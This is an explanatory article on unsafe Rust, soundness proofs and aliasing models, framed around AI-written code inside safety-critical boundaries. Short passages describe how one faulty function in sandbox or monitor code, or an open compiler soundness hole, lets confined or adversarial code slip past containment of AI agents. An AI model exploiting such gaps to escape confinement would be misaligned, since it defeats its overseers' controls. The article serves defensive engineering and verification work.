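# AI-written code inside safety-critical encapsulation boundaries: the evidence from unsafe Rust

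## What an encapsulation boundary is and how one wrong line breaks it

An encapsulation boundary is the border of a module (a named unit of source code) whose code alone can keep or break a condition that the rest of the program relies on. In much software, a small part inside such a boundary handles memory directly, without automatic checks, and everything built on top is safe only if that part is correct. Rust, a programming language for operating systems, browsers and other low-level software, makes that part visible by requiring programmers to mark unchecked operations with the keyword `unsafe`. Research on Rust therefore bears on the newer question of how far people can rely on AI models to write the code inside the boundary.

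### Safe and unsafe Rust

Languages such as C leave memory management to the programmer, and the classic mistakes are reading memory that the program has already released and writing past the end of an array. Rust's compiler prevents these mistakes with rules about ownership and borrowing. Each value has one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes away. Other code may borrow the value through references. At any moment, a value can have either many references that only read or a single one that can write. According to *Understanding Ownership*, a chapter of Rust's official textbook, a program that breaks these rules does not compile, and the rules do not slow down a program that compiles.

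The rules also reject some correct programs. Rao, Yang and Xu (2024), in *Characterizing Unsafe Code Encapsulation In Real-world Rust Systems*, give the example of a doubly linked list, a chain in which each item's two neighbours both point to it and the item must stay changeable. For such cases Rust has unsafe code, in which the compiler permits operations whose safety it cannot check. The paper lists five: following a raw pointer (a memory address with no guarantees), calling a function marked `unsafe`, using a changeable global variable, reading a field of a union (memory shared by several types), and implementing an unsafe trait (a set of functions with extra obligations for whoever writes them).

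In front of a function, `unsafe` declares that callers must meet conditions the compiler cannot enforce, and around a block of code it records that a programmer has checked those conditions. The documented conditions are called the function's safety contract. *Keyword unsafe*, a page of Rust's standard library documentation, gives the contract for `set_len`, which overwrites the recorded length of a `Vec`, Rust's growable array. The new length must not exceed the array's capacity, and the program must already have filled every element between the old length and the new one. The program still compiles if a caller violates these conditions.

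A breach leads to undefined behaviour, an operation to which the language gives no meaning. The compiled program may then do anything, including crash, return a wrong answer or appear to work. Rust's *Behavior considered undefined* lists the main kinds, among them two threads racing to use the same memory, breaches of the rules on which pointers may access a piece of memory and when, and values that are impossible for their type. It notes that the list is incomplete and that no formal model yet defines what unsafe code is allowed to do. It also warns that undefined behaviour affects the entire program, so a fault in a Rust function can corrupt C code that the program calls, and vice versa.

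Programmers wrap unsafe code in a safe interface, a set of functions that ordinary Rust code may call without the `unsafe` keyword, so that callers don't have to read a safety contract before every array access. Parts of the standard library work this way, as *Unsafe Rust* explains in Brown University's edition of the textbook. A safe interface is sound if no program written only in safe Rust can cause undefined behaviour through it. This definition, which researchers have since put into mathematical form, covers every possible safe program, including careless and hostile ones. An interface can therefore be unsound even if every program now using it runs correctly.

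A guarantee's trusted computing base is all the code, tools and hardware that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. The US standards agency NIST gives an older security definition in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, which covers all the protection mechanisms in a computer system that together enforce a security policy. For a Rust program's memory safety, the base includes the compiler, the processor, and the unsafe code in every library the program uses. It also includes some safe code, as a small example shows.

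### A buffer with one bad function

The type below manages a block of bytes. It stores the block's address, the number of bytes in use (the length) and the number of bytes the block can hold (the capacity).

```rust
pub struct Buffer {
    ptr: *const u8, // start of the block
    len: usize,     // bytes in use
    cap: usize,     // bytes the block can hold
}

impl Buffer {
    pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> Option<u8> {
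        if i < self.len {
            // SAFETY: i < len, and len <= cap
            Some(unsafe { *self.ptr.add(i) })
        } else {
            None
        }
    }
}
```

The function `get` compares the index with the length and then reads the byte without further checks. This is correct as long as an invariant holds. An invariant is a condition on data that must be true whenever other code can observe the data. Here, the length must be at most the capacity, and the first `len` bytes must contain real data. Suppose the module's constructor, which creates a `Buffer`, establishes this invariant. Then, for a buffer whose length and capacity are both 4, `get(2)` returns the third byte and `get(6)` returns `None`.

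Now someone adds a function to the same module, perhaps intending to write the code that obtains a larger block later:

```rust
    pub fn grow(&mut self) {
        self.len *= 2;
    }
```

After a call to `grow`, the length is 8 but the capacity is still 4. A caller using only safe Rust then calls `get(6)`. The check passes because 6 is less than 8, and the program reads the third byte past the end of the block. That byte may be part of a password or unused memory. The compiler accepts the program without a warning.

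The faulty line contains no `unsafe` keyword. A reviewer who searches for the keyword will find `get`, with a sensible check above the read and a correct comment beside it, and have no reason to open `grow`. The whole module therefore needs review. Ralf Jung made this argument with an almost identical function in *The Scope of Unsafe* (2016), and complained that even academic researchers had assumed it was enough to check the functions containing unsafe code.

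Jung also considered the objection that the unsafe code may be to blame, since a wrong length would be harmless without the unchecked read in `get`. He accepted the premise but not the conclusion, because people would fix such a type by deleting the bad function, not by rewriting the unsafe code to tolerate a wrong length. He then compared the vector with a second type that has the same three fields and the same bad function, but no unsafe code that relies on those fields. The function does no harm in that type. The compiler can't distinguish the two cases because it has access to the fields and their types, but not to the meaning the author has given the fields.

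Even a one-character change can make a function unsound. The chapter *Working with Unsafe* in Rust's official guide to unsafe code shows this with a function much like `get`, where `<` is changed to `<=` in a safe line just outside the `unsafe` block. In another of the chapter's examples, a function adds one to a vector's capacity field without allocating more memory. No defensive check inside the vector could catch this, because that field is the only record of how much memory has been allocated.

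Privacy keeps the problem from spreading through the entire program. The fields of `Buffer` are not marked `pub`, so code outside the module cannot access them, and only functions inside it can make the length wrong. If the fields were public, any code in the program could do what `grow` does, and a reviewer would have to read all of it. The boundary can also span several modules of one library that share an invariant, and the audit then covers all of them.

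Inside the border, functions depend on one another. Rao, Yang and Xu turn part of this dependence into a formula for auditors. For a safe method that calls an unsafe function, in a type with a safe constructor, they require

RS(u) ⊆ VS(m) ∪ VS(c)

where RS(u) is the set of safety properties that the unsafe function u requires, and VS(m) and VS(c) are the sets that the method m and the constructor c ensure. In `Buffer`, the unchecked read requires that byte `i` lie inside the block and contain data. The method `get` ensures that `i` is below the length, and the constructor ensures that everything below the length is inside the block and filled. Neither is enough alone. Their paper also counts what it calls the literal constructor, by which code that can see the fields creates a value by filling them in directly, bypassing whatever the proper constructor checks.

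The formula has no term for `grow`, which is neither the constructor nor a caller of unsafe code. An auditor who applies the formula to `Buffer` has to add the condition that no other function in the module undoes what the constructor established.

The crash or leaked byte appears in the caller's program, even though whoever wrote `get(6)` followed every rule of the language and may never have seen the buffer's source. It may take a long time to appear, because the library's tests pass as long as none of them calls `grow` and then reads an index between 4 and 7.

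Distance in time has a similar effect. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (Rao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a type that stores a raw pointer and later reads eight bytes from it. In version 1 the read works at any address, but in version 2 it requires an address divisible by eight. Both versions are reasonable and the function signatures do not change, but the constructor's safety contract now has an extra condition. Code that met the old contract still compiles without a warning but may now cause undefined behaviour.

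### What the compiler could flag

A careful author would have marked `grow` as unsafe and passed the obligation on to its callers, as the standard library does with `set_len`. Nothing prompts the author to do so. A proposal accepted by the Rust project notes that the body of `set_len` contains no explicitly unsafe operation either, so marking it unsafe is purely a matter of discipline. The proposal adds that this discipline is patchy even in the standard library, whose source code documented the vector's capacity invariant but not its length invariant when the proposal was written.

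Their remedy is to let programmers mark a field `unsafe`. If `len` were marked, the compiler would reject `self.len *= 2` outside an `unsafe` block, so a reviewer searching for `unsafe` would find the line. Maintainers accepted the idea after more than a decade of discussion. Rust's *Stabilize Unsafe Fields* describes a preliminary implementation and lists the remaining tooling and the stable release as future work. The line could still be wrong, because a programmer could wrap it in an `unsafe` block, add a comment asserting that it is safe, and leave the capacity at 4.

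Runtime checks can catch some invalid lengths. In one of Rust's own tests, a program with debugging checks enabled calls `set_len` to give a vector of capacity 5 a length of 10, and the test passes only if the program stops with an error. But the check is inside `set_len`, so it doesn't run when a function in the module assigns to the length field directly.

Programmers can also narrow the contract. After a discussion of the safety requirements, Duberstein (2025), in *[PATCH v2 0/4] rust*, proposed splitting `set_len` in the Linux kernel's own vector type into one function that raises the length and another that lowers it. Under the standard library's contract, raising the length requires spare capacity and initialized elements, while lowering it requires neither because it adds no elements.

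### Two kinds of invariant

A length of 8 is a perfectly good number. Nothing about it troubles the compiler, although it ruins the buffer, because the compiler and the library's author rely on different conditions. Jung (2018), in *Two Kinds of Invariants*, named the compiler's condition the validity invariant and the author's the safety invariant. (The accepted proposal on fields speaks of language and library invariants instead.)

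Validity must hold at all times, even in unsafe code. For example, a `bool` must be true or false, so the compiler can save space by using one of the spare bit patterns to mark an optional `bool` as absent. An unsafe line that writes such a pattern into a `bool` immediately causes undefined behaviour. The requirement also applies to private fields, local variables and, as Jung argued in *Why even unused data needs to be valid* (2020), data that the program never uses.

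Unsafe code can break the safety invariant temporarily but must restore it by the time control returns to safe code. When a real vector grows, its code updates the pointer and then the capacity, and between those two steps the fields do not agree. This does no harm because no outside code can access the vector then. Jung pointed out that nobody could write a vector if the compiler assumed that the safety invariant held at every moment.

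Another reason he kept validity and safety apart is that a tool should be able to check validity while a program runs, but often cannot check safety. A function that takes a `bool` and returns a number is safe if no valid input makes it cause undefined behaviour. Deciding that for an arbitrary function amounts to solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Despite the mistake in the buffer code, the program has done nothing undefined when `grow` finishes. Miri, an interpreter that reports undefined behaviour as a Rust program runs, would report nothing until a later call read past the block. If a run never made such a call, Miri would miss the mistake.

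### The same shape in containment software

Containment software means sandboxes, code verifiers, monitors and similar programs that limit or watch what other programs do, and much of it is built like the buffer. A sandbox may keep a record of the memory that a confined program can use and compare each access with a stored limit. If one function sets the limit too high, accesses beyond that memory can pass the check, and the confined program can reach memory that belongs to its host. The confined program may also be hostile and try every index until one works, whereas an ordinary program would request index 6 only by accident. AI models now write low-level code of this kind, including code that confines or watches AI agents. A reviewer who reads only the lines marked `unsafe` in a model's change would miss the mistake in `grow`.

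## What formal proofs say about safe interfaces over unchecked code

The definition of soundness covers every safe program that could use an interface, and most of those programs do not exist yet. Xu (2025), in *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis*, puts the definition into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, a safe function f is sound if and only if

∀P: (P has no unsafe code ∧ P calls f) ⇒ P never reaches undefined behaviour

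where P is any program that the compiler accepts. The condition on P extends to the libraries it uses, except for library functions that are themselves sound in this sense. The definition also assumes that the compiler is correct.

Testing cannot establish a statement of this kind, because each test runs one program and the formula covers all programs. Tests of `Buffer` miss its fault unless one calls `grow` and then reads too far, and a test can execute undefined behaviour and still pass. A library with 20 functions has 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls, before counting different arguments. Callers can also pass in their own code. A sorting function, for example, runs a comparison that the caller wrote, which may stop with an error halfway through or return contradictory results. Bae (2026) reported in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* that unsafe code in Rust's own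 standard library had wrongly relied on callers' code to behave correctly, and that in some cases a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger undefined behaviour.

For types with private data, Xu adds a condition on every method, whether or not it contains unsafe code. Let SI be the type's safety invariant and SC(m) the safety contract of method m. For every value i that m turns into i′, the condition is

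(i satisfies SI ∧ the call satisfies SC(m)) ⇒ (i′ satisfies SI ∧ no undefined behaviour occurs)

This adds what was missing from the auditors' formula that Xu had published with Rao and Yang. Because `grow` is a safe function, its contract is empty and every call satisfies it. But `grow` can leave the length above the capacity, so that i satisfies the invariant and i′ does not. Under Xu's rule, a function that can leave behind a value that violates the invariant must be marked `unsafe`.

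Xu proves a general theorem that undefined behaviour occurs only if a program contains unsafe code and violates that code's contract. The proof is short because it assumes that every unsafe function has a contract and that keeping the contract is always enough to prevent undefined behaviour. The framework specifies who is responsible for each obligation. Proving that a particular function meets its obligations also requires an exact account of what the code does to memory.

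### Types as claims about memory

*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gave such an account for part of Rust, and the first machine-checked proof that a realistic subset of the language is safe. The usual way to prove a language safe is to show that a well-typed program always has a next step and is still well typed after taking it. That method needs a fixed list of typing rules, but every Rust library with unsafe code in effect adds its own. For instance, the basic rules forbid changing data through a shared reference, but `Mutex`, the standard library's lock, allows it.

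The team therefore used an older method that defines when code behaves as its type specifies, regardless of how the code is written. A function with unsafe lines can meet this definition even though its body could never pass the typing rules.

The proof begins with λRust, a small language the team designed, in which each operation is defined mathematically. λRust resembles the form Rust programs take midway through compilation, and it includes ownership, borrowing and lifetimes (a lifetime is the part of a run during which a reference is valid). A λRust program that reaches an operation with undefined behaviour has no next step and is said to be stuck, so a safe program is one that never gets stuck.

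λRust leaves out traits, and it assumes simple memory in which all threads see synchronized changes in the same order. Jung's blog post *RustBelt* (2017) adds that the model does not support unwinding, the clean-up that runs when a Rust program panics, or stops on an error. Bugs of the kind that Bae traced to unexpected panics are therefore outside it.

Next, the team gave every type a reading, which is a statement about the memory that a value of that type owns. They wrote these in separation logic, a logic for reasoning about programs that handle pointers. The statement p ↦ b means "I own the byte at address p, and it contains b". The statement A ∗ B means that A and B both hold, for separate pieces of memory. Two variables can't both own the same byte, because joining their claims with ∗ would give a false statement.

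In simplified form, the reading of a `Buffer` with address p, length n and capacity c is

```text
Buffer(p, n, c)  =  n ≤ c
                    ∗  p ↦ b₀  ∗  …  ∗  p+n−1 ↦ bₙ₋₁    (n bytes of data)
                    ∗  p+n ↦ ?  ∗  …  ∗  p+c−1 ↦ ?      (c − n spare bytes)
```

where ? stands for memory that may contain anything, including nothing meaningful. This is the invariant from the buffer's comments, with one addition. It also claims ownership, so no other part of the program can free or overwrite the block in the meantime.

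Each type in the formal model also needs a second interpretation, which defines what a shared reference to it permits. For most types, a shared reference permits only reading, but for `Mutex` it lets any thread change the content after obtaining the lock. *Safe Systems Programming in Rust*, an overview of the project, explains that the lock's run-time check prevents two threads from having exclusive access at once. The second interpretation lets the model cover libraries that make exceptions to the basic rules.

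The first of the proof's three parts covers the safe language. For each typing rule of λRust, the team proved that if the rule's premises hold under the readings, its conclusion does too. Borrowing required a new logic of lifetimes. When a program lends out a buffer, the proof splits ownership in two. The borrower may use the memory for the lifetime, and the owner keeps the right to reclaim it afterwards.

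In the second part, the team proved that a complete program never reaches undefined behaviour if it satisfies the reading of its type. They needed to do these two parts only once.

The third part recurs with every library that contains unsafe code. Somebody has to prove that its functions satisfy the readings of their types. Jung and colleagues did this for λRust versions of ten library components, including `Mutex`, `Rc` (a pointer that counts its users) and `thread::spawn`, which starts a thread. The parts then combine:

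If a safe program P is well typed against the interfaces I₁, …, Iₙ, and each library Lₖ satisfies the reading of Iₖ, then P never reaches undefined behaviour when it runs with L₁, …, Lₙ.

Each library's proof is independent of the other libraries and of the program that uses them, so ten libraries need ten proofs rather than one for each of the 1,023 ways to combine them.

### Where the buffer's proof fails

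The function `get` in `Buffer` meets its duty. Its caller lends it a buffer that satisfies the reading, and the comparison establishes that i < n. For such an i, the reading includes the claim p+i ↦ bᵢ, which means that `get` may read the byte at p+i and that the byte is initialized.

The function `grow` receives a mutable reference. It can change the fields freely during the borrow, but when the borrow ends, the value must satisfy the reading again. If `grow` starts with Buffer(p, 4, 4), the proof must establish Buffer(p, 8, 4) at the end, which requires 8 ≤ 4 and four more bytes of memory than `grow` was given. The proof therefore fails at the end of `grow`, before any bad read has happened.

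A half-full buffer fails for another reason. With length 2 and capacity 4, `grow` sets the length to 4, which is within the capacity. But Buffer(p, 4, 4) requires data in all four bytes, and the last two are still spare. A later `get(3)` would read memory that the program never filled. This is also undefined behaviour, but a tool that checks only for out-of-bounds access would not detect it because the address is inside the block.

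The person writing the proof could instead choose a reading that allows n to exceed c and covers only the bytes that exist. `grow` would then pass when the buffer is full, but `get` would fail, because i < n would no longer imply a right to byte i. No reading can make every function in the module pass. If one did, the theorem would rule out undefined behaviour in the program that calls `grow` and then `get(6)`, but that program reads past the block. The proof thus contains an exact counterpart to Jung's earlier argument that reviewers must check the whole module.

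Work on the model also exposed a bug in the real standard library. Rust marks a type `Sync` if several threads may safely refer to the same value at once. In RustBelt, the meaning of a shared reference can depend on which thread holds it, and a type qualifies as `Sync` if it does not. `Cell`, a container whose content a program can change through a shared reference without locking, does not qualify. A thread uses a `MutexGuard` to access the data behind a lock. The compiler inferred from the guard's fields that a guard around a `Cell` was `Sync`, and the library contained no declaration to override this. Safe code could therefore have two threads write to one `Cell` at the same time. The fix was to add the missing declaration. No existing line was wrong, so a search for faulty lines, marked `unsafe` or not, would have found nothing.

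### Proofs closer to real Rust

The RustBelt proofs cover versions of the libraries that the team rewrote in λRust, not the source files that the compiler reads. *RustBelt Meets Relaxed Memory* (Dang, Jourdan and colleagues, 2020) redid the proofs with a more realistic memory model, in which threads may see one another's writes in different orders, as they can on real processors. This revealed missing synchronization in `Arc`, the version of `Rc` that threads can share. The original proof of `Arc` was correct, but its simpler memory model excluded the behaviour that caused the problem.

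RustBelt's readings cover only safety, so a `get` that always returned `None` would satisfy them. *RustHornBelt* (Matsushita, Denis and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to functional correctness, meaning that code also returns the right results. The reading of a vector then includes the sequence of elements it represents, and a function must change that sequence as its specification requires. Like RustBelt's, these proofs cover λRust versions of the libraries.

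In *RefinedRust*, Gäher, Sammler and colleagues (2024) started instead from annotated Rust source. Their tool translates the compiler's intermediate form of a program into Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, and finds part of the proof automatically. They used it to verify a variant of `Vec`, the standard growable array. The automation doesn't need to be trusted, because Coq checks its output, but the translation stays in the trusted computing base, since the proof doesn't apply to the actual program if the translation misrepresents it.

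*Modular Formal Verification of Rust Programs with Unsafe Blocks* (Rahimi Foroushaani and Jacobs, 2022) brings RustBelt's interpretation of types to VeriFast, an existing verifier for C and Java. VeriFast executes a function with symbols in place of particular values, so one symbolic run can represent any number of real ones. It checks the result against the meaning of the function's type.

A December 2022 report on VeriFast includes an example that shows why checking memory accesses is not enough. A function receives a reference to a reference and overwrites the inner address with zero. It touches no memory that it shouldn't, and the crash comes later, when safe code follows the inner reference. The function is still at fault, because the memory it hands back no longer contains a valid reference. The report described work in progress that concentrated on raw pointers, and it assumed that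 the compiler had already checked each program correctly. Researchers have since used VeriFast on parts of the Rust standard library.

### A destructor that never ran

RustBelt's theorem requires all library proofs to make the same assumptions about what safe code can do. In 2015, shortly before the language's first stable release, Rust's developers discovered that two parts of the standard library relied on incompatible assumptions.

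The library had a function, `thread::scoped`, that started a thread and let it borrow the caller's local variables. It returned a guard whose destructor (code that runs automatically when a value goes away) waited for the thread to finish. The variables would therefore exist for as long as the thread used them.

A contributor named Ben-Yehuda showed that safe code could keep the destructor from running. An `Rc` destroys its contents when its reference count falls to zero. If two `Rc` values point to each other, neither count reaches zero, so the destructor of a guard stored inside one of them never runs. The calling function then returns, and the program reuses the memory that held its variables while the thread is still accessing that memory. Jung and colleagues remark that the bug arose from an interaction between libraries that each seemed safe alone.

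`thread::scoped` is sound only if destructors always run, but `Rc` gives safe code a way to skip them, so Rust could not soundly offer both. Rust's developers chose to let safe code skip destructors and withdrew `thread::scoped`. Years later they added a replacement that runs the caller's code inside a function that waits for the threads before it returns, so its safety does not depend on what the caller does with a guard.

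RustBelt's logic reflects the same choice. A proof may discard a claim to memory at any time, which corresponds to a program leaking the memory, so no library can rely on a destructor running. In early 2015, someone could have written a valid proof that `thread::scoped` was correct by assuming that destructors always run, but the proof would not have applied to Rust, which did not guarantee this.

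Rust may eventually let a type declare whether safe code may leak it. lcnr (2026), in *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly*, expects a rewritten part of the compiler to make it possible to add a trait named `Forget` for this purpose. Existing generic code such as `Rc` would by default accept only types that allow leaking, so the reasoning behind that code would remain valid.

### Holes in the compiler

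Correct libraries are not enough if the compiler accepts programs that the typing rules forbid. On 13 October 2026 a developer, jsnell, in *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*, reported such a case as issue 164250 in Rust's public bug tracker. The following program, adapted from a shorter version that another contributor posted, contains no unsafe code:

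```rust
struct Keep<T: 'static>(Option<T>);

impl<T: 'static> Drop for Keep<T> {
    fn drop(&mut self) {
        // may treat the content as permanent
    }
}

fn main() {
    let text = String::from("short-lived");
    let mut k = Keep(None);
    k.0 = Some(&text); // the compiler should reject this line
}
```

`'static` means that `Keep` may hold only data without short-lived references. The last line of `main` puts a reference to a local string into it, and the compiler accepts this. The destructor can then rely on a guarantee that the program has already violated. This causes no harm in the program as written, but in jsnell's original program the destructor copied the content into a global list. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, reports that when the original program printed from the list after the string was gone, it printed a different string, which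 had probably taken over the same memory.

Contributors found a variant that crashes or prints freed memory with compilers as old as version 1.4, released in 2015. Another variant triggers the fault by placing two values in one array, without assigning to a field. Its author suspected that the compiler generally skips this check when it matches two types. If so, fixing only field assignments would be too narrow.

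The Rust project gave the issue high priority, but not its highest. In its note on the issue, the project reasoned that a bug nobody noticed for 11 years cannot be easy to trigger, and that exploiting it requires a deliberately malicious destructor. Owen reports that the issue page had no timeline for a fix on 14 October.

Issue 160525, filed on 4 August 2026, reports another way to break the same guarantee. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, found the bug while trying to prove that safe Rust is type-safe. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes the resulting five-line program. It creates an array of arrays that contains a boxed integer (a number in separately allocated memory) and takes a reference to one element. The second index in that expression is a piece of code that moves the inner array out and drops it, freeing the integer. The borrow checker,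 the part of the compiler that enforces the rules on references, does not detect the conflict between the move and the borrow, so the reference ends up pointing to freed memory.

Contributors traced the fault to a test version of the compiler from 23 April 2019, when the project switched on a new way of computing lifetimes. The issue was still open on 3 December 2026, and a contributor was working on a fix. Rust's maintainers counted around 178 similar soundness issues open at that point. Anthropic says Claude found several dozen such problems in total, some of which the maintainers have fixed. It classes them as bugs rather than traditional security vulnerabilities, but adds that the example could allow type confusion in code that looks safe.

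These holes do not refute RustBelt, because its proof is about λRust, not the compiler. Rust destructors are implementations of the `Drop` trait, and λRust has no traits, so the proof never covered the rule that fails in issue 164250. Issue 160525 concerns moves and borrows, which λRust does cover, so the fault there is more likely in how the compiler enforces the rules than in the rules themselves.

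The maintainers take the holes more seriously than the note on issue 164250 might suggest. The Rust Project's *Project Zero*, a plan to fix every known soundness bug in the type system, says the holes are obscure and have rarely if ever affected production systems. It also says that one of them will probably be used in an exploit if they stay open, and it rejects fixing only the important ones.

These soundness bugs in the compiler have stayed open because the obvious fixes would also reject correct programs. One of the best known, issue 25860, involves a function that takes a reference to another reference. The compiler assumes that the inner reference lives at least as long as the outer one, because the type would otherwise make no sense. A program can then convert the function to a type that no longer carries this assumption, though the function's body still relies on it. A user of Rust's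 forum complained in *Soundness Concern* that the project had known of this bug for a decade without a concrete public plan. *Project Zero* does set out a sequence of steps, in which bugs of this family come third because they depend on a new trait solver (the part of the compiler that works out which types implement which traits) and on better handling of assumptions about lifetimes.

lcnr announced in August 2026 that the compiler's nightly test versions would use the new solver by default after almost four years of development, and called it the largest single change to the compiler since its first release. According to *Monthly updates* (2026) from Hexcat, a company that works on the compiler, the developers had proposed the solver for the stable release Rust 1.101 by September. The solver mainly prepares the compiler for the remaining repairs, which are separate work. The plan's final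 step is a formal specification of the trait system to check future versions against.

### Code from an unknown author

RustBelt's theorem applies to every safe program, whoever wrote it. If the underlying libraries meet the theorem's conditions and the compiler enforces the rules, safe code from an attacker or an AI model can no more corrupt memory than safe code from a careful expert. A team that accepts code from unknown authors can set the compiler to reject any use of `unsafe` in it. This protects only memory. Safe code can still delete files, run forever or give wrong answers, and the theorem would still hold if a monitor written entirely in safe Rust approved every action it should block.

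With the present compiler, the author's intentions do matter. The argument that issue 164250 is hard to hit draws on 11 years of programmers trying to write working software. It applies fairly well to a model that writes ordinary code and makes ordinary mistakes, but not to an author who wants to get past the checks, or to an automated search that generates many programs and keeps whatever compiles and achieves its goal. Claude's several dozen finds suggest that such programs are no longer rare for someone who looks for them. Owen points to systems that compile and run strangers' Rust code and treat the absence of `unsafe` as proof that the code cannot reach forbidden memory. Until the maintainers close the holes, these systems need a barrier that does not depend on the compiler, such as a separate process with its own memory.

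The theorem guarantees nothing about code inside the encapsulation boundary until someone proves that the code meets its obligations. Once Coq has checked that proof, memory safety no longer depends on the author's skill or honesty, at least within the limits of the model. The author cannot cheat by choosing a convenient interpretation of a private type, because a bad choice makes another function's proof fail. The only way to reduce the obligations is to change the interface, for instance by marking `grow` as unsafe, and callers would see that change.

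## Pointer rules and the tools that check running programs

RustBelt's proofs leave out one kind of undefined behaviour that real compilers exploit. Its model language, λRust, gives a definite meaning to a program in which two mutable references point to the same integer. *Stacked Borrows* (Jung, Dang and colleagues, 2020) points out that a compiler that preserved this meaning would have to give up optimisations that Rust's types ought to allow. A library could therefore be proved sound in λRust and still misbehave after a real compiler optimises it.

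### Why compilers need rules about pointers

Two pointers alias if they lead to the same memory. The function below writes through one reference, then through another, and returns the value behind the first:

```rust
fn write_both(x: &mut i32, y: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    *x = 42;
    *y = 13;
    *x
}
```

If `x` and `y` point to different integers, the function returns 42, and the compiler can return that constant without reading memory again. If they point to the same integer, the function should return 13, so returning 42 would be wrong. The optimisation is valid only if nothing writes to the integer through another pointer between the first line and the last.

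A C compiler usually can't establish this without examining every caller. In safe Rust it follows from the types, because a value can't have two usable mutable references at once, and the Rust compiler makes this kind of optimisation. But unsafe code can turn a reference into a raw pointer, which the borrow checker does not track, and then make two mutable references from it. If a program calls `write_both` with those two references, it gets 13 or 42 depending on whether the compiler made the optimisation.

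Rust's developers want to keep the optimisation, so they have to treat the caller's program as having undefined behaviour. This requires an aliasing model, which is a set of precise rules for which pointers may access a piece of memory, and when. The rules must reject the call to `write_both` just described, accept every safe program, and leave people enough freedom to write data structures in unsafe code.

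### One program on the borrow stack

Stacked Borrows keeps a stack for each memory location, listing the pointers that may still access it. A new pointer goes on top of the stack, and creating it counts as a use of the pointer it came from. When a program writes through a pointer, everything above that pointer leaves the stack for good. Using a pointer that is no longer on the stack is undefined behaviour. (Reads are more lenient, so that several read-only references can coexist.)

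The following program does the same thing as the bad call to `write_both`, without the function:

```rust
let mut n = 5;
let p = &mut n as *mut i32;  // raw pointer
let x = unsafe { &mut *p };  // first mutable reference
let y = unsafe { &mut *p };  // second mutable reference
*x = 42;
*y = 13;
```

The stack for the integer develops as follows, where `t` is the temporary reference that `&mut n` creates before the program converts it to a raw pointer:

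| Step | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|
| create `n` | n |
| create `p` | n, t, p |
| create `x` from `p` | n, t, p, x |
| create `y` from `p` | n, t, p, y |
| `*x = 42` | undefined behaviour, because x is not on the stack |

Creating `y` is a use of `p`, which removes `x`. The program then fails at its first write.

The same rules justify the optimisation in `write_both`. Suppose `x` is at the top of the stack when the function writes 42. Any access through an unrelated pointer would remove `x`. If `x` is still on the stack at the last line, nothing else has accessed the integer, so it still holds 42. If `x` has been removed, the program has undefined behaviour and the compiler doesn't have to preserve what it does. The argument doesn't depend on whether `x` and `y` alias, so it also works when the middle line is a call to an unknown function. Jung and colleagues checked proofs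 of this and similar optimisations in Coq.

They also ran a large part of the standard library's tests under the model and found seven breaches. In two, the library turned a read-only reference into a mutable one, which Rust had always forbidden. In four others, code created a mutable reference that it never used to access memory, but creating the reference invalidated other pointers. The team got the library changed, but took these cases as a sign that the model should be less strict about references a program creates but never uses.

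### What the tree changes

Villani, Hostert and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Borrows*, replaced the stack with a family tree, in which each reference is a child of the pointer it came from. Every reference also has a state, which can differ from one byte to the next:

| State | What the reference may do | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | read, or write for the first time | its own first write makes it Unique, and a write through an unrelated pointer makes it Disabled |
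| Unique | read and write | an unrelated read makes it Frozen, and an unrelated write makes it Disabled |
| Frozen | read only | an unrelated write makes it Disabled |
| Disabled | nothing | nothing |

Under Tree Borrows, a mutable reference starts as Reserved. In the example program, `x` and `y` are siblings below `p`, and creating `y` does not invalidate `x`. The line `*x = 42` makes `x` Unique and `y` Disabled, so `*y = 13` is undefined behaviour. Stacked Borrows rejects the program at `*x = 42` and Tree Borrows rejects it at `*y = 13`, so without the last line only Stacked Borrows would reject it.

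Tree Borrows also allows more with arrays. Programmers who are used to C often take a reference to the first element, convert it to a raw pointer and move it to the second. Stacked Borrows forbids this because the reference covered only one element. Tree Borrows keeps a state for the whole block of memory, so it allows this.

The new model still supports most of the optimisations that Stacked Borrows justified, and Villani and colleagues proved a range of them correct in about 32,000 lines of Rocq (formerly Coq). Compilers can no longer insert a write before the first write in the original program, but they can now swap two neighbouring reads, which Stacked Borrows did not allow.

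Both models need an extra rule for function arguments. Suppose a function writes 13 through its reference argument `x`, calls an unknown function, and then writes 20 through `x`. Deleting the first write would be a useful optimisation, since the second overwrites it. But the unknown function might read the integer through another pointer, print it and end the program. Without the extra rule, that program would be valid because it never uses `x` again, and deleting the write would change what it prints. The models therefore protect a reference argument until its function returns, which makes the read through the other pointer undefined behaviour.

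Villani and colleagues ran the tests of the 30,000 most downloaded Rust libraries to see how much existing code each model rejects. They first removed tests that failed, timed out, used unsupported features or had undefined behaviour unrelated to aliasing. Of the remaining 460,182 tests, Stacked Borrows rejected 6,568 (1.4%) and Tree Borrows rejected 3,023 (0.7%), or 54% fewer. Only 31 tests passed under Stacked Borrows but broke the rules of Tree Borrows, though the true number may be slightly higher because another 431 timed out under Tree Borrows. The percentages are low partly because most of the libraries consist entirely of safe code. The comparison somewhat favours Stacked Borrows because some library authors had already adapted their code to it.

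### What Rust has adopted

By late 2026 Rust had officially adopted neither model. *Towards verifying unsafe Rust programs against Rust's pointer-aliasing restrictions* (2026) notes that the current aliasing rules have no formal definition, are not final, and are likely to be relaxed. In November 2026, Momeu and Sen's *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* still reported no official model.

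According to *Towards verifying unsafe Rust programs against Rust's pointer-aliasing restrictions*, the verifiers RefinedRust, Verus and Gillian-Rust ignore the aliasing rules, which makes them unsound. RefinedRust's proof about a variant of `Vec` therefore does not establish that the code obeys those rules.

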